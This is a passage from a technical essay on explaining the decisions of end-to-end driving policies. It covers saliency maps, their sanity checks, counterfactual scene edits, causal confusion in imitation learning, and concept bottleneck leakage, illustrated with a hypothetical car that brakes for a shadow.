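This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, typically about a tenth of the computation needed for covering up parts of the picture. The maps are also specific to the output. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for each label marks the matching animal, whereas some finer-grained methods produce nearly the same map for both labels.

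The max(0, …) in Grad-CAM keeps only the regions that push y up. PilotNet outputs positive numbers for right turns, so on a left-hand bend the engineer has to explain −y, or the map will show the regions that pushed the steering to the right. Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. They were 14 by 14 squares on the image classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and can be coarser on a driving network. One of NVIDIA's test networks shrinks a picture 640 pixels wide and 135 high to a last layer 17 cells wide and one cell high. A Grad-CAM map from that layer would be 17 vertical strips, which could not separate a lane marking from the sky above it. Saturation can affect Grad-CAM too. If it happens after the last convolutional layer, a feature map that responds to the shadow gets a weight of zero.

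NVIDIA's engineers wanted a method fast enough to run in the car. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) uses no gradients. It averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer, enlarges the deepest average to the size of the one before it, and multiplies the two. It then enlarges the product and multiplies again, layer by layer, until it reaches the input picture. Only regions active in every layer stay bright. At 30 pictures a second, the car has 33 milliseconds for each, and a map took 2.0 milliseconds, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that divides the output into shares and passes them back through the network.

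The method is fast, but it stops at the convolutional layers and ignores the fully connected layers. Replacing all the weights in the fully connected layers with random numbers would make the car steer wildly but leave the map unchanged. The mathematical analysis in *VisualBackProp* likewise covers each pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer, not to the steering angle.

The claim that the highlighted regions affect steering therefore rests on the experiment in which shifting them changed PilotNet's output. This is good evidence, but Bojarski and colleagues first widened the regions by 30 pixels to allow for the larger area of the image that deeper layers cover, so the result supports the rough location of the highlights more than their outlines.

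### Covering parts of the picture

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network, so it suits an outside investigator who can run the policy but may have no right to inspect its weights. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the standard version, in which a grey square moves across the picture while the researcher records the output y. The credit for a region is y for the full picture minus y with that region covered. The method uses measured outputs, with no approximation.

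Covering one square of the picture at a time and rerunning the network for each position is slow. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) tested a 64-pixel square that moved 8 pixels at a time over a picture 224 pixels wide and high, which takes 21 × 21 = 441 runs for one map. A computer just fast enough to run a policy 30 times a second would need about 15 seconds. Their own method, RISE, covers random parts of the picture thousands of times and scores each pixel by the network's average output over the runs in which that pixel was visible. They used 4,000 runs for one network and 8,000 for another, and 8,000 would take the same computer nearly four and a half minutes.

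Occlusion would give the right result, 2.7 for the shadow and 0.3 for the van, if the engineer could remove each object completely from the shadow-braking car's view. A small grey square hides only part of an object. If it covers a quarter of the shadow and s falls from 1 to 0.75, the braking stays at 3.0, so every position over the shadow gets a credit of zero. The grey square also looks rather like a shadow on the road. If the network treats it as s = 0.5, even a square large enough to cover the whole shadow doesn't change the braking. Editing that removes objects realistically avoids this second problem and belongs with counterfactual tests.

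### Attention, and the part of it that did nothing

A designer can also build the map into the policy. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, added an attention layer to a steering network much like PilotNet. Its convolutional layers turn each picture into a grid of 10 by 20 locations, with 64 numbers for each. The attention layer computes a score eᵢ for every location from those numbers and from the network's memory of earlier frames, and turns the scores into weights:

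αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e₂₀₀))

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so an average location gets 0.005. The network multiplies each location's 64 numbers by that location's weight before computing the steering. The weights therefore help determine the decision, and the map needs no extra computation. On about 16 hours of driving, attention did not make the steering noticeably worse. On one dataset, the average error was 2.54 degrees without attention and between 2.44 and 2.56 with it, depending on the setting.

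A high attention weight means only that the later layers received the information. They may not have used it, so the weight can't be read as a reason for the decision. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. The attention layer has to pass them on so that the rest of the network can rule them out.

A second stage then tests which of the attended regions affect the steering. It samples 500 points from the image in proportion to the attention, groups them into blobs, blacks out one blob at a time and runs the network again. Blobs that change the network's output stay on the map, and the rest are removed. On two datasets, this stage removed 62% and 58% of the blobs. The raw attention map, if presented as an explanation, would therefore have highlighted mostly regions that did not affect the steering.

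The remaining map is also open to doubt. Kim and Canny measured how much less accurately the network matched the human driver, which is not quite the same as how much its steering changed. Testing blobs one at a time can also discard real causes. If the car can follow either the left or the right lane marking, covering just one changes nothing, so both are removed from the map. Sundararajan and colleagues object that in a network with memory, like this one, an input can also influence the output through the memory, which the attention weights do not show.

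Later designs also use attention. In *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention*, Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues (2020) divided the view in a driving simulator into 48 overlapping boxes and trained separate attention layers for commands such as "turn left". They report better driving with attention than without. Their smallest box is half the height of the picture and a quarter of its width, so a van and its shadow would often fall in the same box. A Berkeley thesis, *Explainable and Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles*, bases written explanations on attention maps.

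### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map depends on what the network learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

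The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back, produced maps that did not change in the weight test even when every layer was random, and neither did those from its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps still showed the crisp outline of a bird when the network could no longer recognise anything. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an ordinary edge detector, which involves no network, produces very similar images.

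Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the credits became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the network's top layers were randomized. But the bird was still visible in the map, because the method multiplies by the input image. People who judge these maps by eye can easily miss a broken network.

Researchers have replied in two ways. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) accepts the test and modifies two of the methods that multiply by the picture, which removes most of the leftover outline. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the test. In its tasks, each picture contains two objects, but only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test and highlighted the correct object. The paper concludes that the test may be too weak to rank methods.

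The shadow-braking car supports that conclusion. Its gradient map would pass the weight-randomisation test, since different weights would give different gradients, yet the map wrongly attributes the braking to the van. Failing the test is a good reason to distrust a method for debugging, at least on the kind of network where it failed, but passing proves little. Researchers still use the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising the weights considerably changed the maps of a new image classifier.

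### Deleting pixels in order of credit

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that score an individual map. In the deletion test, they remove pixels in order of credit, highest first, and plot the network's output against the share removed. A good map makes the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. In the insertion test, they start from a blurred picture and restore the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. They reported average scores on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, for methods including LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around one picture.

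| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Moving square | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

The tests were partly a reaction to scoring maps by whether they highlight the object a person would point to. Such scores can reward plausible maps over faithful ones. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, a faithful map highlights the road and gets a lower score.

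For the shadow-braking car, deleting the shadow first and then the van reduces the braking from 3.0 to 0.3 to 0. Deleting the van first reduces it from 3.0 to 2.7 to 0. The areas under these curves are 0.3 and 0.7 of the maximum, and a lower score is better, so the deletion test correctly favors the map that ranks the shadow first. But this assumes that deletion removes each object cleanly. The standard procedure sets deleted pixels to black, and the car brakes just as hard for a blacked-out shadow. The scores become about 0.98 for the shadow-first map and 0.93 for the van-first map, so the test now favors the wrong map.

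Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that an output may drop simply because the network has never seen such a damaged picture. Petsiuk and colleagues found that restoring an oval region on a plain background can make a classifier report a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred picture. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) adds that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. A developer who reports only one of the two scores may have chosen it because it makes their method look better.

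### Moving the tunnel

Even with an accurate saliency map, the viewer has to infer how the policy used the highlighted region. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers had made such inferences about agents trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on video games. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of these went beyond where the agent was "looking" and proposed what it had learned. Only three came with any further experimental evidence.

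They then tested three such claims of their own by changing the state of the game, so that the agent saw a normal screen rather than a damaged one. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and according to a well-known story, agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim at it. The map highlighted the tunnel, but when the researchers moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways, the highlight did not reliably follow, because it had depended heavily on location.

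In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it now and then, or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the points the agent earned, by different amounts, but the credit given to the score hardly changed. The researchers also tested the third claim, that the agent watches enemies more closely as they approach. Moving the enemies had almost no effect on their credit (all correlations were below 0.07 in size).

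Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool and not an explanatory one. This seems right, though their experiments undermine people's interpretations of the maps more than the maps themselves. The Amidar map showed that the score mattered, and tampering with the score did hurt the agent's play, but the map could not show how the agent used the score. The experiments also cover one type of agent in two simple games, and a driving policy trained on varied roads may depend less on exact positions.

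### When a map is good enough

Current driving policies make some of this harder. FROST-Drive, for example, takes in a driving intent and the car's speed as well as images. If the instruction to turn caused most of the braking, a map of the images alone would not show this. VisualBackProp would still highlight part of the image, because it rescales every map so that the brightest point is 1. Integrated gradients can also attribute part of the decision to speed and intent, and completeness then shows how much is left for the images. Many newer networks process images with transformers, which compare patches of an image with one another, so methods built on stacks of convolutional layers must be adapted and rechecked.

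For an engineer, a map is good enough to suggest what to test next, because a wrong suggestion wastes only some time. Sundararajan and colleagues found a design fault this way in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. Several atoms had received identical credit although they had different neighbours, which should not happen. It happened because the network did not fully combine its information about atoms and bonds. Another network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

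Maps are also useful for sorting large numbers of recordings. An engineer could have a computer find every braking event in which most of the credit falls outside the lane, and review those first. During training, a series of maps can show whether a network is learning to use sensible cues. Bojarski and colleagues saw lane markings emerge over 32 passes through the data. When two methods disagree, as the gradient and integrated gradients do about the shadow, the engineer can test the feature in question. If the shadow in the recording is lightened in stages from s = 1 to s = 0, the braking stays at 3.0 until s drops below 0.25.

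## Testing what would have changed the decision

Lightening the shadow and watching the braking is a counterfactual test. The engineer picks a candidate cause and changes only that, which produces a changed version of the situation called a counterfactual. The engineer then reruns the same version of the policy on it and compares the two outputs. The test also needs a control, which is a change of about the same size to something that should not matter. If the control alters the braking as much as changing the candidate did, the engineer has learned nothing about the candidate.

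For the shadow-braking car, whose rule is b = 2.7 × min(1, 4s) + 0.3 × v, the tests give these results:

| Change to the scene | s | v | Braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Control: repaint a patch of empty road | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Remove the shadow, keep the van | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Remove the van, keep the shadow | 1 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make the shadow half as dark | 0.5 | 1 | 3.0 |

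The shadow was the main cause, but an engineer who only made it half as dark would have wrongly ruled it out. To find how light the shadow must be for the car to brake half as hard with the van present, set b to 1.5:

10.8s + 0.3 = 1.5, so s = 1.2 ÷ 10.8 ≈ 0.11

The shadow has to lose about 89% of its darkness.

The separate effects of the shadow and the van add up to 3.0 only because this rule adds them. Another car might brake at 3.0 for either one alone, and removing just one would then change nothing, so it is worth removing candidates in pairs as well.

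### Removing the wrong object on purpose

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, show why this kind of test needs a control. They showed vision-language models video from just before real accidents and asked whether to stop, slow down or keep going. They then removed the object that caused the accident and asked again. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision 45.7% of the time when they removed the cause, 45.7% when they removed an irrelevant object, and 45.8% when they removed a piece of background. Without the last two figures, the first would have looked like good evidence that the model's decisions depended on the cause of the accident. Most of the other models were about as unselective, while people changed their decisions mainly when the cause was removed.

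Some models also choose their outputs partly at random, so a decision can change even when the scene doesn't. Rerunning the policy on the unedited recording shows how much the decision varies by chance. Using the same random numbers in each run removes this variation.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough recent test on driving policies. They took real camera frames with a pedestrian near the car's path, erased the pedestrian, filled the gap with plausible background and reran six publicly released policies. For comparison, they kept the pedestrian but made the picture dark and bluish, as if at night. For each edit, they measured how far the planned path moved, averaged over the next 2.5 seconds.

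Erasing the pedestrian changed each policy's plan only 0.23 to 0.47 times as much as darkening the image did. Yang and colleagues treat lighting as irrelevant to the correct plan. That is debatable, since a careful driver might well slow down in the dark, but three of the six policies planned to go faster, one by 37%. Darkening is also a much bigger edit than erasing one person, because it changes every pixel. Pasting the same kind of filler onto empty road, an edit closer in size, had only 5% to 17% of the effect of erasing a pedestrian. Most of the small effect of erasing the pedestrian therefore came from the pedestrian's absence, not from the editing itself.

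Yang and colleagues also checked whether the plans moved in a useful direction. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of where the pedestrian was about to be. In only 15 of these cases (1.9%) did the pedestrian's presence both move the plan by at least half a metre and add at least half a metre of clearance. This is surprisingly few, but the test has limits. Each policy planned from a recording and never drove the car. Most of the recorded cars were standing still, so in all but 53 cases the researchers had to give the policy an invented speed of 4 or 8 metres per second. If a policy also uses earlier frames, that speed may have contradicted the images, which came from a stationary car.

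### Erasing a van from a video

An edit is useful only if the object is gone. Yang and colleagues checked their edits with a separate object detector, which detected a pedestrian in all of the original pictures and in 8.5% of the edited ones.

Many policies take input from several cameras and several moments at once. If the engineer erases the van from only the latest frame, the policy receives a video in which the van vanishes, and it may respond to the disappearance. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore traced each object through every frame of every camera that showed it. For one model, 157 objects required 1,332 outlines, about 8.5 each. The team used the edits to test whether such models' written reasons match their driving.

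The researchers also asked five people to rate three object-removal tools. ObjectClear scored highest, averaging 4.61 out of 5 against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, probably because it also erases an object's shadow, reflections and glare. They discarded any edit that left a trace of the removed object, such as the red glow of a tail light after the vehicle was gone.

For the shadow-braking car, the best-rated tool would lead the engineer to blame the van wrongly, because it would erase the van and its shadow together and the braking would fall from 3.0 to 0. A cruder tool that erased the van but left the shadow would give the right braking figure for a road without a van, 2.7. But the network might respond to the oddity of a shadow with nothing to cast it, as it can to blacked-out pixels. Unedited recordings of parked vans on cloudy days are a good check, because they show a van without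 a deep shadow.

Inputs that the engineer leaves unchanged can also skew the test. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector to list the objects in a scene, a vision-language model to propose an edit that fits the scene (for example, adding a pedestrian only where there is a crosswalk), and an image editor to make the change. It keeps the car's past motion and route the same, so any difference in the decision comes from the image. But if the car had already begun to slow for a pedestrian, its speed record still shows the slowing after the pedestrian has been edited out. Testing the moment when braking began, rather than a moment halfway through, reduces this problem.

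### Searching for the smallest change

So far the engineer has had to guess what to change. A computer can also search for a change that flips the decision, and it may find one that nobody would have suspected. The search minimises

decision error + λ × size of the change

where the decision error is large until the policy gives the decision that the engineer asked for, and λ sets how much the search prefers small changes.

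If the search can alter every pixel freely, it usually finds an adversarial example, in which a change too faint for people to see flips the decision. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that adversarial examples are formally equivalent to counterfactual explanations. They differ in whether the change means anything to a person. The usual solution is to search the settings of a network that generates realistic street scenes, so that every image the search tries looks like a street.

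*STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) applied this to a network that decides from a single picture whether a car may move forward or must stop. The software divides the picture into kinds of region, such as road, car, building and traffic light, and describes the appearance of each kind with a list of numbers. The search adjusts only these numbers, so the layout of the scene and the weights of every network involved stay fixed. The search flipped the decision more than 99.5% of the time.

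Users can also restrict the search to one kind of region. In one scene, where a stopped car blocked the way, turning the traffic light green was enough to change the network's decision to moving forward. Red or green gleams on building fronts could also change the decision. Both are serious faults, but a saliency map could have hidden the first, because highlighting the traffic light would have looked reasonable.

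Some of the edited pictures also had a slightly different road texture. The supplement to *STEEX* treats this as a possible sign of a false cue, but it could also come from the generator, which never redraws a scene perfectly and introduces small differences even in regions that the search leaves alone. The right control is to have the generator redraw the picture with no changes and run the network on that.

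Because STEEX fixes the layout, it cannot show that a car's position matters. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction with a generator that builds each scene from 40 blobs. Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, shape and angle, and a longer list for its appearance. The size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all these numbers, which favours altering a few objects over altering everything slightly. The search can move, add or remove objects as well as recolour them. It showed that the network's decision to stop depended on the distance to the car in front and on that car's brake lights. In one scene, brake lights on a different car would have been enough to make the network stop, which the researchers had not expected.

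They then tested whether such pictures help people find a fault. They trained a network to judge whether a car could turn right, and deliberately made it respond to cars on the left as well. Twenty people saw its decisions with counterfactual pictures, and 20 others saw the decisions alone. The people with the pictures correctly predicted 70% of its decisions on new scenes, compared with 52.5% for the others. When asked what they had understood, 65% of the people with the pictures mentioned the left side, and nobody in the other group did.

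STEEX and OCTET explain networks that give a yes-or-no answer about a single image, which are much easier to explain than a policy that plans a path from video. Newer generators produce better images, but they have mostly not yet been used to explain driving policies. For example, *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* edits scenes object by object with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind most current image generators, but its tests use simple textured shapes and faces.

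World models, which are networks that generate what a car's cameras would record next given what the car does, may help with video. According to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), Waymo has used one to replay a recorded drive along a different route. Such a replay shows how the world might have responded if the car had acted differently, but explaining a decision requires finding out what the policy would have done if the scene had been different. An investigator needs both to find out whether a car that had ignored the shadow would have passed the van safely. The answer would depend on the world model's prediction of the street, so that prediction would need checking as well.

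### The brake light on the dashboard

A counterfactual test shows what the policy responded to, which may be very different from what the human drivers in the training data responded to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that copies the driver can learn to brake when the light is on. It does very well on recordings, because the light and the braking almost always occur together. On the road, the light is off when a pedestrian appears, so the network does not brake.

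In one experiment, researchers showed policies the last action as a number in a corner of the screen in three Atari video games. The policies with the number either needed many more demonstrations to play as well as those without it or never did. In Pong, the policy with the number predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings better than the policy without it, but scored lower when it played the game.

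An earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, which de Haan and colleagues reanalysed, showed the same pattern. A policy given its car's recent positions fitted the recorded drives better than one without them. But it covered about half the distance (144.92 against 268.95) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38), so a developer who chose between the two by their error on recorded drives would have picked the worse one.

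Their remedy is to test which features the network should use. They describe each situation by a short list of features, 30 of them in Pong, and train one network to play with any subset hidden. There are about a billion possible subsets (2³⁰), far too many to try, so they let the network play with a few dozen, record the scores and fit a simple model of how much each feature helps or hurts. In Pong, this kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the printed number. The method can also ask an expert what to do in situations where the network's action depends on which features are hidden, though this did not work on the Atari games.

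This method uses the same logic as removing the shadow, but to repair the policy rather than to explain it. It needs features that separate the real causes from the false ones, and de Haan and colleagues had tried it only in fairly simple settings. It also needs the policy to act during training, which is much safer in a game than on a road.

Later researchers have found the same fault in many places. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and others that repeat their last action. It also notes that some researchers attribute such failures to the policy drifting into situations the expert never met, rather than to confusion about causes. Whichever explanation is right, each case has needed its own fix or costly extra help from an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for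 another.

In current cars, the planner is most likely to rely on the record of the car's own speed and movement instead of the scene. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) proposes processing that record separately from the images to prevent this. An older approach, listed in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), hides the past motion at random during training. An engineer can check for the problem directly by keeping the images the same and changing only the recorded speed. If a car that appeared to be slowing for a cyclist stops slowing when its speed record is made steady, the cyclist was at best part of the reason it slowed.

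### An agent with a script

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a deeper problem that the team met while working on DARPA's explanation programme. They trained an agent to play Amidar, the maze game that Atrey and colleagues also used, until it regularly finished most of the first level. The agent seemed to dodge enemies cleverly by turning into a side path at the last moment. The team wanted to produce explanations such as "It went west to avoid the enemy. Without the enemy, it would have kept going."

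Druce and colleagues could not get sensible explanations of what would have changed a game-playing agent's decisions. When they changed the situation, the agent did not react in any consistent way. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect the agent rather than their software. They ran the game with fewer enemies or none, with parts of the maze already coloured in, and with the player moved elsewhere. Some of these changes should have made the game easier, but they report that the score "plummeted" every time. They give no figures. The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met. They compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, with no idea what the character would do in a different scene.

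They call the agent's actions "fundamentally unexplainable", which is slightly too strong. Each move had causes, and an engineer with enough time could list the changes to the screen that would have altered it. But the agent lacked a reason that carried over from one situation to the next. "It had learned this move for this screen" is a faithful explanation. It is also useful, because people can see from it that they shouldn't rely on the agent in other situations.

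An explanation of a decision is general only if it predicts what the policy does in other situations, and an engineer can test this. Suppose the engineer claims that the car brakes for dark shadows, and collects 100 other recordings in which it braked beside one. If removing the shadow at least halves the braking in 95 of them, the claim is good. If removing it reduces the braking in 50 and increases it in the other 50, the shadow affected every decision, but "it brakes for shadows" doesn't explain any of them.

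Real policies can resemble the second case. Yang and colleagues found 121 cases in which a pedestrian had clearly changed the plan. The new plan gave the pedestrian more room in 43 of them and less room in 42. The policies differed a lot. DiffusionDrive seldom reacted but usually moved the right way when it did, while SimLingo, trained in simulation, moved towards the pedestrian more often than away. Telling such policies apart can take a lot of data. The researchers estimated that, for most of the policies they tested, it would take between 57 and 1,326 frames to show that the policy responds to danger at all.

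Training on more varied situations helps a policy cope with new ones. In CoinRun, a game that generates new levels, Druce and colleagues found that after training on 10,000 variants, one learning algorithm coped with 90% of new levels, and the algorithm from the Amidar experiment coped with 80%. A driving policy trained on millions of different streets has probably memorised less than the Amidar agent, except perhaps in the rare situations where accidents happen.

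### The gardener and the Queen

Even when a policy responds consistently, many different changes would usually have altered its decision. Druce and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an old puzzle about flowers that died because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the gardener's failure to do so sounds like an explanation, because watering them was the gardener's job. Druce and colleagues know of no general way to make a computer rank counterfactuals as people do.

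Ranking the changes by size does not settle which one to show, because the smallest might be a gleam on a building, which an engineer would want to know about but a passenger would find baffling. An engineer needs the changes that point to missing training data, while an investigator needs to compare what the car responded to with what a competent driver would have responded to. Jacob and colleagues let the user choose which kind of region to change, which works for an engineer who can try them all.

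The risk is greater when the manufacturer chooses which changes to report and someone else has to judge the decision, because the manufacturer could truthfully mention only the van. An investigator should therefore ask for every change the manufacturer tried, including those that made no difference, and the size of each effect.

Changes that people can name are also hard to translate into changes a computer can make to the network's input. Druce and colleagues note that if a car fails to detect a pedestrian, a helpful explanation might be that it would have detected them in brighter clothing. But the input is pixels, and no single change to the pixels corresponds to "brighter clothing". Lightening every pixel of a coat might make it look more like a lamp than a coat, and the network's response to that image would not establish whether it would have detected the pedestrian in a yellow jacket.

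To solve this, they trained a second model on the results of many experiments. It takes features that people can name, such as a pedestrian's height, position and clothing colour, and predicts what the first network will do. They later used the approach to explain StarCraft agents to players. People can use such a model to answer questions about clothing directly, but the answers are only as good as the model's match to the network that makes the decisions.

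## Making the decision pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck avoids the need for a second model like that of Druce and colleagues by putting the named features inside the deciding network. A concept here is a feature of a situation with a name that people understand, such as "close to cyclist". The first part of the network turns the input into one score for each concept, and the second part computes the decision from those scores alone:

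c = g(x) and y = f(c)

where x is the input, c is the list of scores and y is the decision. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a simple way to build one out of almost any neural network. They resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match people's labels for that concept.

### What the layout guarantees

Suppose a new version of the shadow-braking car scores two concepts, "dark shadow on the road" and "parked van", and its second part applies the old braking rule to those scores. Beside the van, both scores are 1 and the car brakes at 3.0 metres per second squared. An engineer can set the shadow score to 0 by hand, rerun the second part and get 0.3. Erasing the shadow from the picture gave the same result, but that needed an image editor and a check of the edited image.

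The second part receives only the scores, so two pictures with identical scores must lead to the same decision, however well or badly the network was trained. This guarantee fails if the network has a side channel, which is any route from the input to the decision that avoids the scores. Koh and colleagues describe two such designs. In one, the second part receives the picture as well as the scores. In the other, the network computes the concepts alongside the decision, so changing a concept by hand does not affect the decision. A passenger looking at the screen could not tell either design from a real bottleneck.

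Passing the decision through named units does not guarantee that each unit represents the concept it is named after. A unit is called "parked van" because training pushed its score towards the labels for parked vans. The score may still match those labels poorly, or it may match them well but also respond to other things.

Those labels are the main expense, because every training example needs a record of which concepts are present as well as the right decision. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays with 10 clinical features each, and 11,788 bird photographs with 112 attributes each, or about 1.3 million labels for the birds. The network needs the labels only during training. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a method that converts one layer of a trained network using only a small labelled subset, which would suit a company that already has a working policy.

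There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the second part learns from the true labels and meets the first part's scores only in use. In sequential training, the first part learns its concepts, and the second part then learns from the scores that the first part produces. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

decision error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Koh and colleagues compared all three with a standard network that had no concepts.

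| Training | Error in X-ray grade | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. On the birds, joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it also lets the network adapt its concepts to help with the decision. The weight on predicting the concepts correctly, λ, was only 0.01 for the birds.

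### A van score that carries the shadow

Suppose the engineers had labelled only one concept, "parked van", and trained the new car to copy the old one. In this invented example, every recording contains a van. Half the recordings are sunny, and in those the old car brakes at 3.0. The other half are cloudy, and in those it brakes at 0.3. The label is "yes" every time, so the second part cannot use it to distinguish the sunny recordings from the cloudy ones.

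The network can get round this by making the score 0.99 in sun and 0.90 under cloud. Both count as "yes", so the concept is 100% accurate. The second part then applies

b = 0.3 + 30 × (score − 0.90)

which gives 3.0 in sun and 0.3 under cloud. The screen shows "Parked van: 99%". If an engineer sets the score to 0.90 by hand, the braking falls to 0.3, which seems to confirm that the van caused the hard stop. The score did cause it, as the layout guarantees. But the part of the score that mattered came from the shadow.

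This is called concept leakage, which occurs when a score carries information that its name does not suggest. An engineer can detect it here with a counterfactual test, in which erasing the shadow from the picture lowers the van score although the van is still there.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when the concept part of a network was trained before the part that makes the decision. Their network had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true answer to both concepts was therefore always no, and a network relying on those answers should have been right 50% of the time. They trained the concept part without the odd-or-even task, and the second part, trained on its scores, was right 69% of the time.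 The scores contained extra information because they reflected how much each digit looked like a 4, for example.

Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another of their tests, the correct answer depended on three independent facts, but the network had labelled concepts for only two. It still scored 0.999 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A standard network given the true yes-or-no labels for the same two facts scored 0.875, so the first network's concept scores must also have contained information about the third. Driving probably resembles this case more than the digit test, because nobody can list everything that matters on a road.

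*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) lists missing concepts, too little weight on the concept labels, and scores that can hold too much information among the main causes of leakage. In one of its examples, the right answer was "yes" if either of two concepts was present. When λ, the weight on the concept labels, was 1, the score for the first concept already contained some information about the second. At 0.01, that score followed the final answer more closely than the concept it was supposed to measure.

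### Closing the leak

Rounding each score to yes or no before the second part receives it removes the leak, but the car no longer drives like the one it was meant to copy. In the van example, 0.99 and 0.90 both become 1, so the second part has to brake equally hard in sun and cloud. The braking value that minimises the average squared error is (3.0 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 1.65.

Adding "dark shadow" as a second labelled concept solves both problems and lets an engineer see the fault on the screen, but somebody has to think of the shadow first. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) instead looks for concepts that an ordinary driving network has already learned, and suppresses them to see what changes.

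Researchers disagree about whether rounding is enough to prevent leakage. Parisini and colleagues hold that a network with yes-or-no scores and independently trained parts cannot leak by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about the input, much as enough arbitrary questions can identify a person. These positions are partly compatible, because independent training provides a protection that rounding alone does not: the second part learns only from true labels, so it cannot learn a hidden code in the scores.

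Another remedy is to change the training. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that ordinary training requires each score to predict its concept but lets it encode other information too, which in the worst case could be the entire picture. They add a penalty for anything in the score that the concept label could not have predicted. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to pulling the score towards +3 when the label is yes and −3 when it is no. All the vans would then get nearly the same score, whatever the weather. Because training balances this penalty against the decision error, a weak penalty will leave some of the leak in place.

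An evaluator can also measure how much a bottleneck leaks. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares the network's accuracy with the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts, and treats any surplus as leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a harsher test by shuffling the concept labels among the pictures and retraining the network. The labels no longer describe the pictures, so a network that relies only on its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 10% on a task with ten equally common answers. For a driving policy, a fair equivalent of chance would be the error of a car that always takes the average action.

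Some leakage may be tolerable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leaky networks can still give useful partial explanations and accept corrections. That is probably right for an engineer choosing what to test next. An investigator can tolerate less leakage, because the leaked information may have caused the accident.

### A bottleneck in a robotaxi

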